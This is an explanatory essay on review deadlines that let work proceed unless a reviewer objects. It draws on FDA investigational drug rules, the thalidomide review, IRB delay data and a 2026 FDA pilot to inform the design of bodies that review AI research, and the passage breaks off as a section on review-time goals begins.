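# Default-to-proceed deadlines in research review: drug trials, permits and AI

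## What a review deadline does and why reviewers delay

A default-to-proceed deadline is a rule that lets work lawfully start if the reviewer has not objected by a fixed date. American drug law sets one for trials of unapproved drugs. To test such a drug in people, a company files an investigational new drug application (IND) with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the application goes into effect thirty days after the agency receives it, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, an order that stops the trial until the company resolves stated problems. The trial also needs approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee, often at a university or hospital, that reviews research on human subjects. Federal law sets no deadline for the IRB's decision, and the trial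 cannot start until the board approves it.

Anyone designing a body to review artificial intelligence research must choose one of these two arrangements or something in between. A default-to-proceed deadline might stop the body from delaying by default, but it might also let through dangerous work that a slower reviewer would have caught. Much of the evidence on both points comes from older reviews of drugs, construction permits and chemicals.

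### The four parts of a clock

Every review clock has a starting event, a length, a list of things that pause it, and a rule for what happens if the reviewer hasn't responded when time runs out. People often call any fixed time for action a "shot clock", regardless of what happens if the reviewer misses it.

The thirty-day clock for an IND starts on the day the FDA receives the application. Other clocks start only when the reviewer accepts an application as complete, so the reviewer controls when they start. Neither kind of clock covers work done before filing. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants researchers to be free to choose their own IRB, describes a rare-disease study on stored samples that took two and a half years to win approval. The university made the investigators use an "IRB writer" on its staff. The first draft took six months, and contradictory edits then passed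 back and forth through the same writer. When the Institute described the protocol to an independent board, the board estimated that review would take about seven days and cost $1,105. A thirty-day limit on the university committee's decision would not have shortened the delay before the first draft, which was at least six months of the total.

The length of the review period limits how much reviewers can check and affects which tools they need. In the preamble to its 1987 *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, the FDA answered a commenter who wanted most clinical holds to wait until the company had exhausted its appeals. The agency replied that the trial process gives reviewers little time to decide, and that it had designed the hold procedure accordingly. A reviewer with thirty days and no quick way to object would have no real power to stop a trial.

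A clock stop, or tolling, pauses or restarts the deadline, usually because the reviewer says the application is incomplete. Reviewers need some power like this, because otherwise an applicant could file a few vague pages and wait for the deadline to pass. But without a limit on clock stops, a reviewer can extend a thirty-day deadline indefinitely by asking another question each month.

### What silence can mean

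The same thirty days can have very different effects, depending on what the law attaches to the end of them.

| Meaning of silence at the deadline | Position of the applicant | Who has to act next |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | May start work | The reviewer, to stop it |
| A missed target | Still waits | Nobody |
| A right to sue | Still waits, but can ask a court to order a decision | The applicant |
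| Refusal | Has a negative decision | The applicant, by appealing or filing again |

Some laws that treat silence as permission provide for deemed approval, also called tacit approval, in which the applicant gets a permit without an official signing it. The IND rule gives the applicant less. If the FDA has not objected by day 30, the application takes effect, but the FDA can still place a hold on a trial already under way. A review-time goal is a target for finishing reviews, and missing it does not allow the applicant to proceed.

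Treating silence as a refusal can help an applicant, because the applicant can appeal a refusal. Under the Federal Tort Claims Act, a person with a claim against the US government may treat six months of agency silence as a denial and go to court. An IRB works by affirmative approval, which means research may start only after the reviewer says yes. It has no deadline after which silence counts as a decision, so a researcher can't treat the delay as a denial and challenge it.

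Legal scholarship on agency deadlines deals largely with the right to sue. In *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, Gersen and O'Connell (2008) observed that their field had written at length about how Congress, presidents and courts control agencies through appointments, procedures, budgets and White House review, but surprisingly little about control over timing. They asked whether deadlines change how long an agency's work takes, which procedures it uses and how much the public participates. These questions matter for research review because a reviewer can meet a deadline by reviewing less.

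Congress often sets such deadlines. Mastrodimos (2023), in the *Stanford Law Review*, notes that one set of amendments to hazardous-waste law in 1984 contained at least forty-four for the Environmental Protection Agency. Mastrodimos also reports that federal agencies have missed more than 1,400 statutory deadlines. That count does not show what share of deadlines agencies miss, and many statutory deadlines are for writing regulations rather than deciding applications. Still, it is good evidence that putting a deadline in a statute does not ensure that an agency will meet it.

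Courts can make a late agency act, but the process is slow. In a 2018 case that Mastrodimos cites, a federal appeals court upheld an order giving the Department of Energy a new deadline of two years to remove at least one ton of plutonium from South Carolina. Judges have long recognised that delay does harm. Wu (2025), in the *New York University Law Review*, quotes a 1980 decision that delay can "deprive regulated entities, their competitors or the public of rights and economic opportunities". A lawsuit over delay will rarely do much for a researcher whose grant runs for two years.

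An expiring restriction is a ban or hold that lapses on a set date unless the authority that imposed it renews it with fresh reasons. For example, a temporary restraining order that a US federal judge issues without notice to the other side expires within fourteen days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side consents to an extension, and the reasons for an extension must go on the record. A default-to-proceed deadline requires the reviewer to act once, at the start, to stop a project, while an expiring restriction requires the reviewer to act again at each expiry date to keep it stopped. This suits cases where the reviewer objected early and with little information.

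### Why a reviewer may prefer delay

If a reviewer approves a project and it injures someone, there is a named victim, the reviewer's signature is on file, and investigators will ask why the project was approved. If the reviewer instead delays a good project for six months, the researcher loses time and perhaps staff, and some patients get a treatment later than they might have. Those patients will never know about the delay, and nobody will open an inquiry into it.

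Pearce (2026), in *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, traces this argument to the economist Sam Peltzman, who concluded in 1973 that the 1962 requirement to prove a drug effective before sale had slowed new medicines without measurably improving safety. A year later Wardell documented a "drug lag", in which Americans waited years for drugs already on sale in Britain and continental Europe. By Pearce's account, Eichler and colleagues argued in 2013 that drug regulators lean towards avoiding the visible harm of approving a bad drug and give too little weight to the invisible harm of withholding a good one. Pearce applies the same reasoning to IRBs, whose members usually do not have the disease under study.

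According to the Institute for Progress, the US health department suspended or restricted federally funded research at eight major hospitals and universities between 1998 and 2002, including Duke and Johns Hopkins. Inspectors concentrated largely on procedural lapses, such as gaps in documentation, and universities responded by hiring compliance staff. IRBs faced no comparable penalty for slowness. Universities generally fund their boards from pooled overhead, so a slow review never shows up in the board's own budget. Many investigators would criticise their boards to the Institute only anonymously.

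Estimates of how many deaths review prevents and causes are much less reliable. Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, draws on Simon Whitney's book *From Oversight to Overkill* to argue that the stricter IRB system since the 1990s probably prevents a single-digit number of deaths per decade and causes tens of thousands by blocking life-saving studies. The second figure depends on guesses about what the blocked studies would have found. The first is no easier to establish, since nobody can count the reckless studies that researchers didn't propose because they knew a board would review them. Peltzman's evidence concerns proof of efficacy before sale and has no direct bearing on ethics committees.

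Reviewers also feel some pressure to be quick. In June 2026 the US health department announced a department-wide programme on clinical trials, which Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer and the Future of US Clinical Trial Access* (2026) describes as a response to a competitiveness problem involving speed and regulatory efficiency. Such pressure probably reaches the head of an agency well before it reaches a committee member reviewing a doubtful protocol.

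### An illustration with invented numbers

Let *p* be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that a project causes serious harm. If the harm happens, the reviewer is blamed, which carries a penalty of 100. Delaying the project carries a penalty of 0.5, roughly the annoyance of a few complaining emails. Writing a reasoned objection carries a penalty of 3, because the reviewer has to find the fault, explain it and defend it.

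Without a deadline, the reviewer weighs the expected blame from approving, 100*p*, against the burden of delaying, 0.5, and delays whenever *p* is above 0.5%. If silence counts as permission after thirty days, delaying no longer stops the project. The reviewer can then avoid blame only by objecting, which carries a burden of 3, and so objects only when *p* is above 3%. The deadline therefore lets projects with a risk between 0.5% and 3% go ahead instead of waiting.

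If a hundred projects with a 2% risk each go ahead by default, two are expected to do harm. Whether the public should accept that depends on what the projects are worth, which the reviewer's calculation leaves out. Suppose a harm counts as a loss of 100 for the public, as it does for the reviewer, and each project brings a benefit of 1. The public would then want to stop every project with a risk above 1%, so the reviewer was too strict without the deadline and is too lax with it. If each project brings a benefit of 5, the right cut-off is 5%, and the deadline moves the reviewer closer to it, but not far enough. Under the deadline, the cut-off depends on the burden of objecting, which isn't tied to the value of the research.

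The deadline's gain also disappears if objecting becomes too easy. If reviewers learn to send a standard letter citing "insufficient information on risk", at a burden to them of 0.5, the cut-off drops back to 0.5%. A default-to-proceed deadline must therefore require specific reasons for an objection and give someone the authority to reject empty ones. The cut-off doubles to 6% if the public blames a reviewer only half as much for harm after silence as for harm after a signature.

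So far the reviewer has known *p*. Suppose instead that the reviewer has to read each application to learn its risk, and that of a hundred applications, ninety-eight are harmless and two each have an even chance of causing harm. A reviewer who reads them all will object to those two. A reviewer who runs out of time on day 30 knows only that the average risk is 1%, which is below the 3% threshold, and so objects to none of them, with one expected harm as a result. Without a deadline, the same reviewer would have held the applications until there was time to read them, and the delay would have had some value.

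### How long ethics boards take

The strongest reply to the blame argument is that reviewers are often slow because they lack staff or because the application lacks information. Figures published by IRBs give this reply some support.

The Common Rule, which governs most federally funded research on human subjects in the United States, makes it easier for a board to wait than to refuse, much as in the illustration. It sets no time limit for a board's initial decision. A board that disapproves a study must give its reasons in writing and let the investigator respond, but a board that has not yet decided does not have to give reasons. Most studies that need the full board also need renewal at least once a year, so a late board can halt work already under way.

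Typical waits run from several weeks to a few months. AAHRPP (2022), which accredits research-protection programmes, reported median times for its academic organisations, counted from when an application was complete. These were 43.5 days for full-board approval, 22 days for expedited review (a lighter procedure for minimal-risk studies) and 12 days for a finding that a study is exempt. Mount Sinai's *IRB Annual Dashboard 2025* (2025) reports a median of 73 days and a mean of 93 from first submission to the final letter, in a year with 150 initial full-board approvals.

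Some reviews take far longer than the typical one. Indiana University's *Research Compliance Activity and Turn-Around-Time (TAT) Summary Report* (2025) shows a full-board median of 14 days and a mean of 37 for the third quarter of 2024, so some files must have been very slow. In *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations*, researchers sent the protocols for two studies to 34 boards. No board objected to either study, yet the time to a final vote ranged from 0 to 130 days, with a median of 38.5. Because the boards were reviewing the same protocols, differences in risk cannot explain a spread that wide. Fear of blame might vary from board to board, but meeting calendars and workloads seem like simpler explanations.

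*A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* (Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues, 2017) provides the most detailed evidence on workload. It covers 807 clinical trials approved in 2014 at five University of California campuses. Approval times were longer where there were more protocols per staff member and shorter where a larger share of staff were certified. The median committee review time was 57 days for three of the fifteen committees and 28.5 days for the other twelve. Reviews by other offices, for matters such as biosafety and insurance billing, added more time. At three campuses, 15% of trials needed three or more of these additional reviews, and the median approval time was 58 days. At the other two, half the trials needed that many, and the median was 85 days. Caligiuri and colleagues, who wrote from the perspective of IRB directors, also pointed out that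 delay can be entirely appropriate when a protocol needs revision. They did not measure the quality of the reviews, so their data cannot distinguish useful delay from waste.

Much of the wait takes place outside the board. Of Mount Sinai's mean of 93 days, the IRB office accounted for 44, and study teams, sponsors and other offices for 49. *Research ethics review at University Eduardo Mondlane (UEM)/Maputo Central Hospital, Mozambique (2013–2016)* reports that approval by a new committee in Maputo took an average of 56 days across 222 protocols. More than 90% of the protocols first required more information or corrections. Investigators took an average of 36 days to answer the committee's comments, and the committee then needed 3 days to finish. A deadline that paused while investigators revised their papers would not have shortened this longest stage, while one that kept running would have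 forced the committee to object or let flawed protocols through.

Min-Fu Tsan went further in a reply to Pearce, arguing that no data show that IRB review delays trials. Pearce (2026), in *Responses to Commentaries on "Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It"*, answered with a list of studies. In the most telling one, a board's turnaround fell from 63 days to 18.8. That seems enough to defeat the claim that boards add no avoidable delay. It does less to support the blame argument, because the board cut its turnaround by 70% while just as exposed to scandal, so a good part of the original wait was probably queueing.

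The queue has also grown because of what critics call "ethics creep", the spread of review from risky experiments on people to low-risk work such as surveys and interviews. The Academic Freedom Alliance's *AFA Releases Guidance Statement on Institutional Review Boards* (2026) criticises boards for "delving into areas beyond their remit" and endorses reforms including timely decisions and a defined threshold for minimal risk. At the median academic organisation in AAHRPP's figures, 9.5 staff handle 1,721 active studies, and only about 225 of those are full-board cases.

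Several boards have become faster without a legal deadline. Median approval time in the California study fell from 103 days in the first quarter to 62 in the third, while the campuses were receiving monthly reports on their data. Some of that drop may come from the sample, which included only trials both received and approved in 2014, so an application filed in September counted only if it was approved within about four months. In a flu-vaccine trial described by the Institute for Progress, hospitals that handed review to one central board got approval in 81 days on average, even though some of them still repeated parts of the review themselves. The other hospitals averaged 121 days. Mount Sinai's IRB office cut its part of the average expedited review time from 43 days to 26 between 2024 and 2025, while the part taken by study teams and other offices stayed at 38 days.

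## US drug law from automatic approval to the 30-day trial clock, 1938 to today

US drug regulators have worked under a default-to-proceed deadline since 1938, though American ethics boards never have. The deadline first applied to the sale of new drugs. Congress abolished it for sales in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, and a thirty-day version now applies to drug trials.

### The sixty-day rule

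In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an effective drug against bacterial infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical similar to antifreeze, and the mixture killed 107 people, many of them children. Companies did not then have to show that a drug was safe before selling it (Bren 2001). The FDA could fine Massengill only for misbranding, because the company had called the product an "elixir", which must contain alcohol, and it contained none.

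Congress responded with the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938), which required review before sale. A company could not sell a new drug across state lines until it had an effective application on file. The application had to include full reports of safety tests, a list of ingredients, a description of the manufacturing methods and samples of the label. The application took effect on the sixtieth day after filing unless the government acted first.

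The government could postpone the effective date by written notice, to at most 180 days after filing, if it needed the time to study the application. It could also refuse the application, but only before the effective date and after offering the company a hearing. The grounds for refusal included inadequate tests, results that failed to show safety, poor manufacturing controls and too little information to decide. The company therefore had to prove that its drug was safe, but the government had to act in time if it found the proof inadequate.

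Removing a drug was harder once its application had taken effect, because the agency had to offer another hearing and then find either that new evidence showed the drug was unsafe or that the application contained a false statement. The Act also prohibited companies from advertising that an application had taken effect, presumably so that buyers would not mistake the lack of an objection for an endorsement.

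The Act's section on new drugs had no rule for incomplete applications. In practice, according to Bren, if an FDA medical officer told a company that its application was incomplete, the agency treated it as withdrawn. The company had to resubmit it with more data, and the sixty days started again. The agency could stop the clock this way without limit.

At least one applicant disputed that the practice was lawful. The makers of a drug called Krebiozen submitted an application on 15 April 1954 and received a letter forty days later calling it incomplete in two respects. In *Durovic v. Richardson*, they argued that the application had nevertheless taken effect by law after 60 days, or 180 at most. On that view, the FDA could not have kept a drug off the market for more than six months by asking for more data. It would have had to hold a hearing and formally refuse the application.

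### Kevadon, 1960 to 1962

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide, a sleeping pill, in West Germany in 1957. It didn't require a prescription, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. On 12 September 1960, the William S. Merrell Company applied to the FDA to sell the drug in the US as Kevadon (Warsh, 2018). The application came with glowing reports from Europe and looked routine, so the FDA gave it to its newest medical officer, Frances Oldham Kelsey.

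Kelsey had started work on 1 August. In recollections that the FDA published, she describes reviewing the application with a chemist and a pharmacologist, and says any of the three could hold it up. They all found faults. The long-term toxicity studies were too short, the data on how the body absorbed the drug were inadequate, and the manufacturing controls had gaps. Kelsey reviewed the evidence from patients, which consisted of reports from about thirty doctors. Many read more like testimonials than scientific studies.

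As the sixty-day deadline approached, Kelsey asked a fellow physician, Barbara Moulton, for advice. According to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, Moulton told her that instead of approving or rejecting the application, she could call it incomplete and ask for more information. Kelsey sent her letter to Merrell on 10 November, fifty-nine days after the filing.

| Date | Days since filing | Event |
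|---|---|---|
| 12 September 1960 | 0 | Merrell files its application |
| 10 November 1960 | 59 | Kelsey writes that the application is incomplete |
| 11 November 1960 | 60 | Without that letter, the application would have taken effect |
| 31 December 1960 | 110 | The *British Medical Journal* prints a report of nerve damage |
| 11 March 1961 | 180 | Last date to which the Act let the FDA postpone the application |
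| 25 May 1961 | 255 | Kelsey writes that Merrell had not been forthright about the nerve damage |
| 30 November 1961 | 444 | Merrell tells the FDA that the German company is withdrawing the drug |
| 8 March 1962 | 542 | Merrell withdraws its application |

Each time Merrell sent more data, Kelsey found the application incomplete again and the clock restarted. The report of nerve damage, a letter from the British doctor Leslie Florence, described painful tingling in the arms and feet of patients who had taken thalidomide for a long time. A postal delay kept the journal containing the letter from reaching the FDA until late January or early February 1961. Kelsey then asked Merrell about the letter. The company's representative, Joseph Murray, had already seen it but had not mentioned it during several telephone calls.

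The nerve damage led Kelsey to ask about pregnancy. While working on quinine during the war, she had learned that rabbit embryos could not break it down as adult rabbits could. A drug that harmed an adult's nerves after a few months might also harm a fetus exposed to it for up to nine months. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy and was unwilling to study it further, though it agreed to print a warning on the label. Murray kept telephoning and visiting, and complained to Kelsey's superiors that she was nit-picking. Merrell had hoped to start selling the drug by Christmas 1960, the best season for sleeping pills. It was still waiting for approval in late 1961, when news of deformed babies arrived from Germany.

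Thalidomide caused deformities in an estimated 10,000 or more children in 46 countries. Seventeen of them were born in the United States.

### What kept the drug off the market

The automatic rule nearly let thalidomide through. Kelsey sent her first letter one day before the application would have taken effect. The FDA reminded reviewers on day 59 of every application because staff feared that someone would be "asleep at the switch", which Kelsey understood had happened once with another drug. The agency had only about a dozen physicians reviewing applications, several of them part-time. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Kevadon was only the second application Kelsey received, so she had no backlog. A reviewer with a large backlog might have spent those two months on something that looked more dangerous than a sleeping pill.

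On day 60 the FDA did not yet know about the nerve damage, which the journal reported seven weeks later. If Kevadon had been on sale by then, the agency would have needed a hearing to take it off the market. Kelsey called that procedure tedious and cited it as a reason to settle every known problem before a drug went on sale.

Kelsey's power to restart the clock prevented all this. Without it, the Act's extension would have run out on 11 March 1961, 264 days before the news from Germany reached the FDA. The FDA could still have formally refused the application by then, on the ground that it had too little information to judge safety. Given the weak studies and the nerve damage, it would probably have had a good case. But it would have had to offer Merrell a hearing and perhaps defend the refusal in court, where Merrell could cite more than three years of sales in Europe. A letter saying that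 the application was incomplete required neither a hearing nor a court defense.

Kelsey could restart the sixty-day deadline without limit, so she could hold a drug back for as long as she had doubts. But she had to write to the company every sixty days and say what was wrong. In that respect her letters worked like an expiring restriction, which lapses unless the reviewer renews it with reasons. The reasons had to be fairly specific, and her colleagues considered it unsporting to put an application aside and then call it incomplete when the time was nearly up. These were office customs, and a reviewer who ignored them could have used such letters to hold up a good drug for years.

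Delay helped in this case because the drug was already on sale in Europe. Kelsey said that her objections about pregnancy were largely theoretical and that she was very surprised when they proved right. While she waited, European doctors were seeing the effects of a drug that millions of people were taking, and one of them, the German pediatrician Widukind Lenz, traced the deformities to thalidomide. If no other country had been selling the drug, waiting would have produced no such evidence unless somebody had done the missing studies. This one success also doesn't show how many useful drugs the same kind of letter delayed.

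A rule requiring affirmative approval would not have removed the danger either. By September 1961, the FDA and Merrell's doctors were discussing a label stating that thalidomide's safety in pregnancy was unknown. Kelsey recalls that Merrell was also willing to print a warning about nerve damage but never quite met the agency's demands. If Merrell had met them that autumn, an official might well have signed an approval for the drug.

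Kelsey could keep Kevadon, Merrell's brand of thalidomide, off the market, but no one at the FDA had the job of reviewing drug trials before they began. The 1938 Act exempted drugs intended solely for investigation by qualified experts and set no clock for their review. Merrell used the exemption to give more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 doctors. Bren reports that these doctors passed them on to nearly 20,000 patients, including several hundred pregnant women. Kelsey recalls that Merrell had led many of the doctors to expect the drug on sale soon and had not pressed them to keep records. The FDA knew of only thirty or forty of the doctors until it demanded the full list in April 1962. By Kelsey's account, ten of the seventeen American children affected by thalidomide could be linked to tablets from these trials and the other seven to drugs obtained abroad.

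### Approval for sale and notice for trials

President Kennedy signed the Drug Amendments on 10 October 1962. Reformers had fought for a new drug law for years, and the thalidomide story, which reached the front page of the *Washington Post* that July, ended the resistance. The amendments required a company to get the FDA's affirmative approval before putting a drug on sale, whereas an application had previously taken effect automatically unless the agency issued an order against it (U.S. Supreme Court, 1973).

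For drugs already on the market under the old rule, Congress provided that any application "effective" on the day before the new law counted as "approved" from then on, according to the transition rule as reproduced by the FDA. Drugs that had reached the market because nobody objected therefore counted as approved, although no official had approved them. The FDA could later withdraw approval if the evidence that a drug worked proved insufficient.

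Comparing the years before and after Congress removed the default-to-proceed deadline is a poor test of its effect, because the same amendments required companies to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, which meant more and longer trials. Lemke (1979), in *Competitive Problems in the Drug Industry*, a study for a Senate committee, held that the effectiveness requirement had contributed to longer development and approval times. By then delay was the loudest complaint about the FDA. Some of that delay may have come from the loss of the sixty-day rule, but the dates alone are not enough to separate that effect from the time needed to prove that drugs work. When Congress later tried to speed up reviews, it chose review-time goals rather than restoring the automatic rule.

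The 1962 amendments and the regulations that followed in 1963 required companies, for the first time, to file with the FDA before giving an unapproved drug to people. A company had to submit its chemical data, its animal studies and a description of the planned trials, including who would run them. It then had to report alarming side effects immediately and everything else at least once a year. Senator Jacob Javits added a requirement that patients consent, after an FDA survey of doctors who had given patients thalidomide found that many of the patients did not know they were taking an experimental drug.

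The official form for this filing was titled "Notice of Claimed Investigational Exemption for a New Drug". The title fits a system in which the company announces its plans and the agency may object. But Lemke describes the company as "seeking approval" to test its drug, and people still often speak of FDA approval for a trial. By May 1979 there were 1,816 active INDs.

The thirty-day wait is harder to date than the duty to file. *Drug Regulation and Policy Formulation* attributes it to the 1962 amendments and explains that it gives the FDA time to review the submission before testing begins. But Kelsey's own list of what changed in 1962 and 1963 includes the duty to file but no waiting period, so the FDA may have added the thirty days by regulation somewhat later. Without a wait, a company could have given the drug to its first volunteer on the day it filed.

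Using different defaults for trials and sales is sensible because a first trial usually involves a few dozen people whom doctors are watching closely, and the FDA can stop it at once. A drug on sale may reach millions before anyone notices a problem, and the company has a right to be heard before the agency removes it. If the FDA wrongly fails to object by the deadline, it therefore does much less harm in the case of a trial. This argument assumes that the trial is small and that the regulator knows about it, and Merrell's distribution of thalidomide met neither condition.

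### How the thirty-day clock works now

The rule took its modern form in 1987, when the FDA rewrote its trial regulations. The FDA said it aimed to protect patients and to conduct reviews "efficiently and with minimal delay". Section 312.40 contains the thirty-day clock, and section 312.42 contains the rules for clinical holds.

The clock counts calendar days. The FDA may tell a company before day 30 that its trial can begin. *Administrative Processing of Clinical Holds for Investigational New Drug Applications* (2023) sets out the procedure for the FDA centre that handles biological products such as vaccines. Staff should ask the company for missing information by day 21 where resources allow. Reviewers must give the division director their recommendation at least two business days before the deadline. If day 30 falls on a weekend or holiday, they must notify the company of a hold on the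 working day before.

FDA's *IND Clinical Holds* (2018), the drug centre's own manual, sets deadlines for written reviews. A reviewer who recommends a hold should finish the review by day 30, or file a short memo by then and the full review by day 60. A reviewer who sees no reason for a hold has until day 60. The FDA may therefore finish documenting why a trial looked safe a month after the first patient has taken the drug. This leaves staff more time for the applications that worry them, but a reviewer may find something on day 45 that would have justified a hold on day 30.

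To stop a trial, the FDA must rely on a listed ground. For a phase 1 trial, the first stage of testing in people, FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives these grounds:

- The trial would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury.
- The investigators do not have the training or experience to run it.
- The brochure that tells investigators about the drug is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete.
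- The application does not contain enough information to assess the risks.
- The trial concerns a life-threatening disease affecting both sexes and excludes patients who could have children because of a possible risk to their fertility or offspring, with some exceptions.

For the larger trials of phases 2 and 3, the FDA can also object that the plan's design is clearly inadequate to meet the trial's objectives. In 1987 one commenter wanted this ground to cover phase 1 as well, arguing that nobody can judge a study's safety without examining its scientific merits. The FDA declined because it wanted to remove obstacles to innovation at the earliest stage. It accepted that a few poor studies might go ahead after a safety review.

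Published examples of reasons for a hold include impurities that suggest a health hazard and animal studies that do not support the proposed dose. In another example, a company plans to dose all its volunteers at once with a drug that could cause a sudden severe reaction, when it should start with one person and wait.

The fourth ground for a hold, too little information, descends from Kelsey's letters, and a cautious reviewer could abuse it in the same way. The regulations and manuals make this harder. Staff must try to settle the problem with the company before imposing a hold, unless patients face immediate and serious risk. In the drug centre, a manager must take part in that discussion. Only a division director, or someone acting as one, can impose the hold, and the hold letter must give specific reasons and the steps needed to resolve them.

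A full hold stops every trial under the application. A partial hold stops only some of them, or part of one. For example, the FDA might let a company give single doses but not repeated ones until there are data to support them. If the FDA puts a hold on a trial already under way, the company may not enrol new patients, and it must take existing patients off the drug unless the FDA lets them continue for their safety.

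The FDA can impose a hold by telephone, with a brief explanation, and send the full written reasons up to thirty days later. A company told on day 30 that it cannot start its trial may therefore wait until day 60 for the full reasons. The agency had first proposed a fifteen-day limit for the letter but decided in 1987 that this might be too short. One commenter asked for forty-eight hours' notice before a hold based on safety, but the agency refused to promise any fixed notice.

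When the company has answered every point in the letter, the FDA has another thirty days to reply. The trial may go ahead if the agency misses the first deadline, but if it misses this one, the hold remains until it tells the company that the trial may proceed.

| What the FDA has to do | Time allowed | Effect of missing the date |
|---|---|---|
| Object to a new application | 30 days from receipt | The trial may start |
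| Send written reasons for a hold | 30 days from the hold | The hold remains |
| Answer a complete response | 30 days from receipt of the response | The hold remains |
| Tell the company that its response is incomplete | 14 days in the drug centre, 30 in the biologics centre | The hold remains |
| Decide on emergency research without patients' consent | 30 days from receipt | The trial may not start |

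The last row comes from a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application (IND)* for emergency studies that enrol patients who are unable to consent. A company needs written authorisation from the FDA before it begins such a study. The FDA has thirty days to respond, as it does for other trials, but the company may not begin if the deadline passes without an answer. The regulations thus apply both defaults to very similar work, and reserve affirmative approval for studies of people who cannot protect themselves by refusing.

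The FDA can still keep the clock from running after it imposes a hold. Its thirty days to review a company's response begin only if reviewers decide that the response addresses every point the agency raised. Reviewers may also continue a hold because of a new fault they find in the response. Suppose the FDA imposes a hold on day 30, sends its letter on day 60, receives a full answer on day 120 and lifts the hold on day 150. The trial then begins five months after filing, even though the agency has met every deadline. If all the trials under an application stay on hold for a year, the FDA may make the application inactive.

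The clock also does little to control a trial after it begins. The FDA observed in 1987 that companies could significantly change a study's direction or scope by amending its protocol, without notifying the agency in advance. It defended its quick and informal hold procedure partly on that ground. The thirty-day wait guarantees reviewers one look before the trial starts. After that, they depend on the company's reports and their own power to intervene.

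A company whose thirty days pass without a hold still needs approval from its ethics board. Advarra's *How the IND 30-day Hold Impacts Clinical Trial Activities*, a guide from a commercial IRB, explains that a company can submit to the board before or after the FDA's clock has run, but that the research cannot begin until the IND is in effect, even if the board has already approved it. The two reviews can run at the same time, and the research can start once both are complete. Full-board approval often takes longer than thirty days, so a company that filed complete applications with both on the same day could easily have the FDA's permission by default while still waiting for the board.

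### How often the FDA imposes a hold

The best figures on clinical holds come from a retrospective study of every initial IND that the FDA's drug centre received in fiscal year 2013. The centre placed 125 of the 1,410 applications (8.9%) on hold within the first thirty days. More than half of those 125 became active within a year.

Problems with chemistry and manufacturing were the most common reason for holds, followed by problems with the clinical plan and then animal toxicology. Holds were about as frequent for rare diseases as for common ones, and about as frequent for academic and other research sponsors as for companies, even though university researchers lack regulatory departments.

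Hold rates can be much higher for drugs that are hard to characterise. *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management* covers the 739 INDs for botanical products, which are made from plants, that the FDA received through 2020. At the end of their first thirty days, 26% of the cancer applications and 25% of the others were on hold or withdrawn. Only 69% of the cancer applications and 58% of the others received an initial decision that the trial was safe to proceed. The 25% figure combines holds with withdrawals and spans many years, so comparing it with 8.9% somewhat overstates the difference. But plant extracts contain many substances in varying amounts, so it makes sense that reviewers would more often lack the information to judge them.

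These numbers are good evidence on speed. In 2013 more than nine in ten applicants got through the FDA's first review without a hold, and they knew when they filed what day it would end. The 9% hold rate is also evidence against the fear that such deadlines will lead reviewers who are short of time to protect themselves by objecting to everything.

Hold rates are almost no use for measuring missed dangers. Two agencies could each receive 1,000 applications, 50 of them dangerous, and each place 90 on hold, a rate of 9%. Yet one might catch 45 of the dangerous trials and the other only 5. Detecting the difference would require following the trials that went ahead, counting the serious injuries and judging whether reviewers with more time would have foreseen them.

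The rate also leaves out much of what reviewers do. Staff must try to resolve problems before day 30, so if a company lowers its starting dose after a telephone call on day 20, its trial counts as having passed. The same is true if the company ran an extra animal study before filing because it expected the FDA to ask for one. Most holds are released within a year, but the company may have fixed a real danger or may have spent months answering a question that did not matter much. Researchers could learn more by asking independent experts to read the letters and judge whether each objection was sound.

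### The 2026 pilot

In June 2026 the FDA proposed a faster route to first trials without changing the thirty-day rule. The FDA's notice, *Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026), cites foreign competition as one motive, noting that China overtook the United States in its share of the world's phase 1 trials in 2021. It also mentions the long-standing shortage of resources for reviewers.

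Under the proposal, a company would work with a "qualified research institution", such as an academic medical centre or a contract research firm, which would help prepare the application and give it a preliminary review. The company would send the FDA each part as it was finished. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) describes the intended order as animal and laboratory data first, then manufacturing, then the clinical plan. The thirty-day clock would start only when the last part arrived. By then FDA staff would have read most of the file, so they might clear the trial early, and they would have had a chance to point out faults before a hold became necessary. Meanwhile, the company could complete its ethics review and hospital contracts.

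The outside institutions would only advise, and the FDA would keep sole authority to decide whether a trial can begin and to impose holds. The agency expects companies to pay the institutions directly once the pilot is over, which would give reviewers a reason to be lenient with clients who want a quick start. A lenient reviewer could waste the FDA's time with a weak application, but could not allow a trial to begin. In the notice, the FDA asks the public how to keep such reviews independent.

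FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus* concludes that the pilot is less about the thirty-day review than about what happens before it. The FDA's estimates support that emphasis. On a page about its wider programme, the FDA says companies could save six to twelve months of development time by submitting only the manufacturing data that a first trial requires. Abolishing the thirty-day wait would save them far less time.

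Reading applications in parts gives reviewers more time without making companies wait longer, and it would suit any reviewer whose applicants produce their evidence in stages. The early parts would have no review deadline, so the FDA could keep raising questions about them indefinitely. But the company would decide when to submit the last part and start the clock, so it could end the discussion and accept the risk of a hold.

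The FDA has since launched the pilot and set 30 October 2026 as the deadline for companies to apply. BioCentury's *FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot* (2026) reported in August that the agency planned to choose the outside institutions by the end of the year and to receive the first applications in 2027.

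## Review-time goals for new drugs since 1992

Since 1962 a company has needed the FDA's affirmative approval to sell a new drug, so the drug stays off the market until the review ends. The 1962 law required the agency to approve an application or offer the company a hearing within 180 days, unless they agreed on more time. The deadline had little force because nothing happened when the FDA missed it. By 1992 the average review took more than 29 months, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026).

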